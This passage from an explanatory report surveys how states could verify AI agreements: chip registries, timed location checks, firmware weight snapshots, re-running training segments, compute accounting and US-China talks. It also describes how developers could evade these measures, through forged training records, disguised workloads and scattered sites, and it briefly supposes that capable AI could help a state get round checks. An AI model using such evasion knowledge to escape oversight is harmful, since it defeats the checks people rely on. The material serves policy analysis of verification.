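| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the steps it covers | Yes, with a commitment | Only if customers' answers come with proofs | No |
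| Comparing answers with the live service | No | No | Partly; may miss small changes | No |
| Expert review of the questions and grading | No | No | No | Partly |

All five methods check a model that the developer has agreed to submit. They cannot reveal a second, undisclosed model, which checks on chips and training runs are meant to detect. Even a flawless test would be only one part of an audit at the higher AI Assurance Levels.

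### The padlock problem

One objection is that an exact proof of a weak test's result creates false confidence. A reader who sees "cryptographically verified" next to a score of 2% may think the model is safe. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually become as simple as the padlock that browsers show for an encrypted connection. But the padlock misled many people, who thought it meant that a website was honest when it showed only that nobody could read the traffic on its way there. Google removed it from Chrome in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant.

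Verification still removes one source of dispute. A developer whose model does badly on a government's test can no longer claim that the government changed the questions, and critics can no longer dismiss a good result by claiming that the model had trained on them. The remaining argument is about whether the questions were any good, which experts can debate without trusting either side. Verification is therefore useful to parties that expect each other to cheat. It is much less useful to a public that sees only the final score, so anyone publishing a verified result should always state which of the four questions it answers.

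Outsiders cannot judge a test if all its questions are secret, so it helps to publish some of them. MLCommons has released 1,200 sample prompts for AILuminate, which uses more than 24,000 in all, so critics can judge the style of the test while most of it stays hidden. An evaluator could also publish its questions once it has stopped using them. If it had made a cryptographic commitment to them before the test, anyone could then confirm that the model had answered those questions.

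## Designs for checking chips and training runs across borders

Google agreed to submit the model that AVERI and Singapore tested, but a government that distrusts a rival also wants to know whether the rival is secretly training another model. Most proposals for detecting secret training start with the chips.

### Why the proposals start from chips

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips, linked by fast connections, for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so data centre operators buy most of them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features small enough for efficient training.

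In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) used these facts to design a monitoring system. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind had trained the year before. Under the design, states declare their chips, inspectors count them and look for undeclared ones, the chips record their work, and inspectors re-run a random part of that work to check the record. Later proposals have kept much of this outline.

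With a reliable record of a training run, inspectors can check its size, what data went into it, how much of it was reinforcement learning and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. They usually start with size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a *compute threshold*, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The parties have to verify the use of all compute above the threshold, and the agreement has to specify which types of chip count.

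### Finding the chips

Each state first lists its AI chips by serial number, owner and site. Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, explain why they think such visits could begin immediately. A state that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could instead send randomly chosen chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests.

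A chip could also show roughly where it is without an inspector visiting. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area down. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The main weakness is that the owner could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, which would let another machine near the server answer in the chip's place.

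The survey *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) lists timed replies among the methods that export officials don't yet use but could build with existing technology. It suggests that export controls would be a good place to test tools for later AI agreements. That makes sense technically, but China may be slow to trust a tool that the United States first built to deny it chips.

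Undeclared chips are the harder problem. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because hidden buildings are hard to find and a developer can spread one training run over many of them. In Shavit's version, an international group of governments would monitor the chip factories, for instance by video, and keep a directory of who owns each chip. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Satellites and spies would look for any chips not listed in the directory.

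### Recording what the chips do

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is computing. Shavit proposed adding a function to the chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would store only a hash of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load a harmless model just before each copy.

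A few weights make a good fingerprint of a training run, because they depend on all the data and settings that produced them. Inspectors who later found a hash of these weights on a chip could ask the developer for the matching weights and a full record of the training run.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the forbidden run. In a slightly simplified form, Shavit's formula is

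chips to inspect ≥ log(1−p) / log(1 − share × c)

Here p is the inspectors' target chance of catching the run, the share is the fraction of all chips that took part, and c is the chance that a participating chip saved a copy during the period. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, c is 95% over 30 days. At that rate, if a developer secretly uses a tenth of its chips for a run, inspecting 47 of the developer's chips gives a 99% chance of catching it, however many chips the developer owns.

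Small runs are much harder to catch. Shavit considered a run of about 10²⁵ operations, spread over a year and using only about 100 of the ten million AI chips he assumed the world would soon have. A 90% chance of catching it would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. For a run more than a thousand times larger, on chips a third as fast, 58 inspections a year would be enough.

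The chips this design would monitor also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until there is one, some chips have to be exempt, and inspectors can verify only the rest. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, which is difficult because different programs store them in different places.

### Re-running a random sample

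Inspectors need to test a developer's training record because it could be false. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat only part of it. The developer saves complete copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The inspectors choose a checkpoint at random, train from it on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. They have to allow a small difference because repeating the same training on real hardware gives slightly different results.

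If a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints is false, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1−f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. The length of the run barely affects these odds, so in a run with 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. If a developer falsified only one segment in a thousand, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

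The calculation assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. This assumption is the weakest part of the design. If such a check works only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching the developer. Re-running segments comes from research on *proof of learning*, a way for companies to show that a model is theirs, and other researchers have since built fake records that pass the original test. A state would be harder to catch than someone stealing a model, because it knows the true record and might spend more on a forgery than on the training run.

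Shavit suggests several defences. Rules could require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate, which would stop a developer from presenting the last part of a long run as a short new one. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training starts, before it knows which weights the chips will record. But in many forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. The training that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 was reinforcement learning, so this gap affects the runs that governments would now most want to check.

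### Checking a claim that chips are only serving customers

A state could declare 100,000 chips and say that it uses them only to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could check this by running a sample of those questions through the declared model again and comparing the answers. The answers might differ even if the claim is true, because models generate text partly at random and chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The operator would have to record the model's random choices, and the inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept.

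Comparing copies of a model's weights from different days also helps distinguish training from serving customers, because only training changes the weights.

Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method that needs no access to code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text, but it is too slow for the updates that chips must exchange during training. At 400 kilobytes a second, it could carry about 100,000 tokens each second, but one full update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take nearly six days. Developers could compress the updates or exchange them less often, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as those techniques improved.

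### Adding up the chip-hours

*Compute accounting* combines the records, samples and limits. A data centre's operator lists everything the chips did, inspectors verify the list, and the operator then shows that the unlisted chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 97% of them, about 2.2 million remain unexplained. An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the unexplained time is enough for at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would need about 13 times as much. But if 3% went unexplained every month, the total would be enough for such a run after 13 months, so inspectors have to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours.

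An operator can also hide work in the time reported for a declared job, by claiming that the job took ten hours when it needed only six. To catch this, inspectors must know how long the job would take if run efficiently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

### Three reports compared

Shavit's paper describes one system. Three later reports survey a wider range of options, and all three address states that try hard to cheat.

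| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Locate chips, rule out large training runs, authenticate model tests | Check rules on models, data and code wherever thousands of chips run for months | Judge which kinds of AI agreement states could verify |
| Main assumptions | Strong political will; governments closely involved in AI development | States conceal violations; checks must protect secrets | Scattered training costs little extra; algorithms improve fast; militaries and spies use AI; treaties cover even their secret uses |
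| Mechanisms | Inspections, location checks, compute accounting, limits on connections | Six largely independent layers | Secure enclaves or devices in the network, with a neutral data centre |
| Readiness | Visits now; most other methods need years of research | Staff-based checks soon; technical ones are open to evasion until research advances | Rules on data centre computing not verifiable now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |

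Harack and colleagues rely most on a neutral data centre, which the rival states would build and guard together. Each state's own data centres would produce cryptographic commitments to the work they had done. The state would later bring the actual code and data to the neutral site. A program there would check whether they matched the commitments and complied with the rules, and only the result would leave the site.

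The reports differ somewhat on timing. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after perhaps only several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues warn that evading such devices will probably remain possible until researchers solve a list of problems. Both may be right, since building a device that records network traffic is easier than proving that a hostile government cannot fool it.

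All three reports conclude that states could eventually verify serious limits on AI. Their shared authorship makes this agreement weaker evidence, since Scher also co-wrote the Harack report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and Baker's. Baker's report is a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review, though Baker and coauthors interviewed 18 experts.

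### Baker's six layers

Baker and colleagues want several systems that could each expose a violation without the others:

1. Security features inside the chips would record what the chips compute. They would give inspectors the clearest view, but a state would have to trust the company that designed the chips, and insecure older chips might need replacing.
2. Network taps would copy the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared job. Operators could add some versions to chips they already own, while the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip.
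3. Sensors would measure physical quantities, such as power use, to estimate how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on secure machines and see whether the total explained the readings.
4. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe, confidential way to report a violation, and a reason to do so. They need no new technology, but they may fail if few people know the secret and all of them are loyal.
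5. Interviews might reveal contradictions between employees' accounts. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could easily abuse them.
6. Intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted messages and hacking. They need nobody's permission, but they can seldom show their evidence to other countries.

If three layers of verification each independently missed 40% of violations, about 6% would get past all three. But a state that controls the building, the electricity supply and the employees' families can attack several layers at once, so the real figure would be higher. Combining technical and human checks helps because forging a power reading does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation.

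### What exists and what is still on paper

| Method | State in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts, cameras | Usable now | An agreement that admits inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews | Usable now | Protection from the staff's own government |
| Secure enclaves | Available on some leading chips; tested on one of Google's models | Resistance to an owner who can open the machine |
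| Location by timed replies | Possible with existing technology | Keys that owners cannot extract |
| Power and current readings | Researchers have recorded real chips | Proof that they work against disguised training |
| Re-running training segments | Research method with known attacks | A version that states cannot fool, and a trusted place to run it |
| Network taps | Designs | Tested devices and reliable analysis of the traffic |
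| Random copies of weights | Design | Firmware that can find the weights, and chip makers willing to install it |

Research on electrical readings has moved furthest towards real measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examines whether the current a chip draws can confirm its declared job. It cites a set of recordings from NVIDIA's H200 chips during training, serving customers and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain the most important case, training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. A method that recognises honest training may still fail when an operator adds useless calculations to change the pattern. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be a serious difficulty, but thought inspectors would do better if they could briefly see the code and learn what each honest job looks like.

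Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips and processes it for later checks. The design is schematic and relies on other methods to find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

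Verification would be simpler if chips could run models but not train them. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, notes a growing market for chips specialised in running models. These chips would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, but a determined state might still use them for it, so an agreement would need chips deliberately designed to be unfit for training.

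### Checking a training pause

Suppose that OpenAI had wanted a foreign government to confirm its 11-day pause in September, and that its chips could already save random copies of weights. The two sides would first need to agree on an exact rule, such as no changes to the weights of any model above a certain size. OpenAI would then list every chip it owned or rented. Cloud companies would confirm the rented ones, a kind of audit that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates as relatively invasive. OpenAI would also publish a cryptographic commitment to the latest checkpoint of each paused run.

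During the pause, every chip that served customers should have held one of a few declared models. If each chip saved a copy of what it held every ten days on average, a chip used for secret training would have had a 67% chance of saving at least one copy in 11 days. If a tenth of the chips were training secretly, inspecting 67 chips at random would give a 99% chance of catching OpenAI. If only one in a hundred were, inspectors would need to check about 690 for the same chance.

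The account of chip-hours would then limit how much training the inspectors could have missed. For 100,000 chips, an 11-day pause is 26.4 million chip-hours. If the inspectors could verify 95% of them, any secret training could have used at most the equivalent of 5,000 chips running for the whole pause. This would not prove that training had stopped, but a rival could decide whether 5,000 chips were enough to worry about. After the restart, inspectors could re-run the first segments to confirm that training had resumed from the published checkpoint.

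The summer pause would have been harder to check because OpenAI let smaller-scale training continue, and inspectors would have had to confirm that every permitted run was small.

Without the special firmware, a government could have used visits, job schedules, cloud companies' bills and interviews. These might have exposed careless cheating, but probably not a well-planned fraud. OpenAI could have made these methods much more effective by switching the chips off, because a power meter can confirm that a building is idle. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million. A company or state that badly wanted to be believed might accept that cost.

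### Missing chips, cheaper training and scattered sites

Compute monitoring covers only the chips inspectors know about. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate many of them. If the directory accounted for 99% of ten million chips, the missing 1% would be 100,000, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Supporters of monitoring reply that old chips matter less as newer ones improve, and that buying, housing, powering and operating 100,000 hidden chips gives spies and whistleblowers many chances to notice. This is a fair answer for a project of that size, but not for one with a few thousand chips.

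Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If that amount halved every year, training a model of the same capability would take an eighth of the compute after three years, and inspectors would need roughly eight times as many inspections to catch the run. An agreement could lower its threshold each year, but it would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses. Shavit responds that the newest abilities, which society has had the least time to adapt to, will probably still appear first in very large runs. Monitoring would then delay the spread of dangerous models rather than prevent it. It would also be too late once somebody had trained such a model, because others could copy the weights and run them on consumer hardware.

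A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore monitor even fairly small data centres, perhaps those with 5,000 chips, and limit the connections between them. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training will work nearly as well as training in one place, but still think states could verify rules on data centres. Because of this assumption, their plan needs far more monitoring equipment, and they acknowledge many open questions about its cost.

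### Secrets, tampering and the power to monitor

The transparency-security trade-off that stopped many arms treaties would be severe in a data centre that also did military work. The designs try to reduce it by giving inspectors only hashes and yes-or-no answers, but somebody still has to open the data to test it. Scher and Thiergart call a computing site that rival powers would both trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that chip inspectors don't see it. States could do this now, before reaching any agreement.

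States could also tamper with the equipment. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But he argues that most such attacks damage the chip, so an inspector could find the traces afterwards, especially if the chip had tamper-evident packaging.

A more awkward problem is that China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's chips contained no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so they prefer separate monitoring devices. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in older factories. Using both kinds of equipment would force a cheat to defeat two systems from different makers.

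A monitoring system could also harm people who have broken no rule. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose private information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. A system that can switch chips off is particularly dangerous because a government could use it to cripple a rival's economy or silence a company. Baker and colleagues recommend covering only very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Shavit also leaves out personal computers, because policing them would mean watching what individual citizens do. These limits are sensible, but they conflict with the aim of catching smaller training runs as algorithms improve.

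### Whether verification can be ready in time

The reports' own estimates are the best argument that verification cannot be ready in time. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the "vast majority" of their methods needed years of research. Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years to add a new security feature to a chip design, put it into production, and get it into enough chips to matter. If the most dangerous developments come sooner, governments will have to negotiate with the tools they already have. Highly capable AI systems might also help a state find ways around the checks.

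Scher and Thiergart reply that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with greater access. If governments reached an agreement tomorrow, they could station inspectors beside the data centres to read the job schedules and question the staff. The models of repeated cooperation also suggest that an early check can deter cheating even if it works only about half the time, unless the gain from cheating is very large.

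However, the quickest methods reveal the most. An inspector who reads job schedules learns far more about a rival's AI programme than one who relies on a sealed device that reports only whether a rule is being kept. A hurried agreement would therefore require states to reveal the most when trust between them was lowest. Harack and colleagues think a few years of preparation could change this, but only if governments want it to. The first steps they suggest, such as better tracking of chips and equipment, don't need a treaty.

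### What the US-China dialogue has done about verification

The United States and China, whose cooperation such a system would need most, have so far agreed only to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement set no starting date for the incident channel and did not define an incident or what information each side would share.

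China's foreign ministry called its AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway" (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible subjects. In November he said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

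Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

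The reported terms of both meetings include no inspections, lists of chips or other means of checking. This hardly matters for an exchange of testing methods, because each side can judge what it receives. It matters more for the military promise, because neither country could easily tell whether a person or a program had chosen the other's target. Harack and colleagues rate AI-enabled weapons as the hardest area to verify, with only limited prospects even after five years of work.

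The incident channel also has a verification problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government could assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A phone call would be weak evidence, since an attacker would also claim that it was an accident. Trustworthy records of the agents' actions would be better evidence, but neither side would want to hand over raw logs from its leading developers.

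Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. California's reporting law may not have covered the Hugging Face attack, so American officials might learn of such an incident too late to warn anyone.

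Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The United States and China also disagree most sharply over chips. The United States announced new restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and is investigating alleged smuggling of advanced chips to China. If China declared all its chips, it would reveal which American restrictions had failed. American negotiators could offer to ease some controls in return for monitoring, as Shavit suggested in 2023, but neither government has publicly proposed this.
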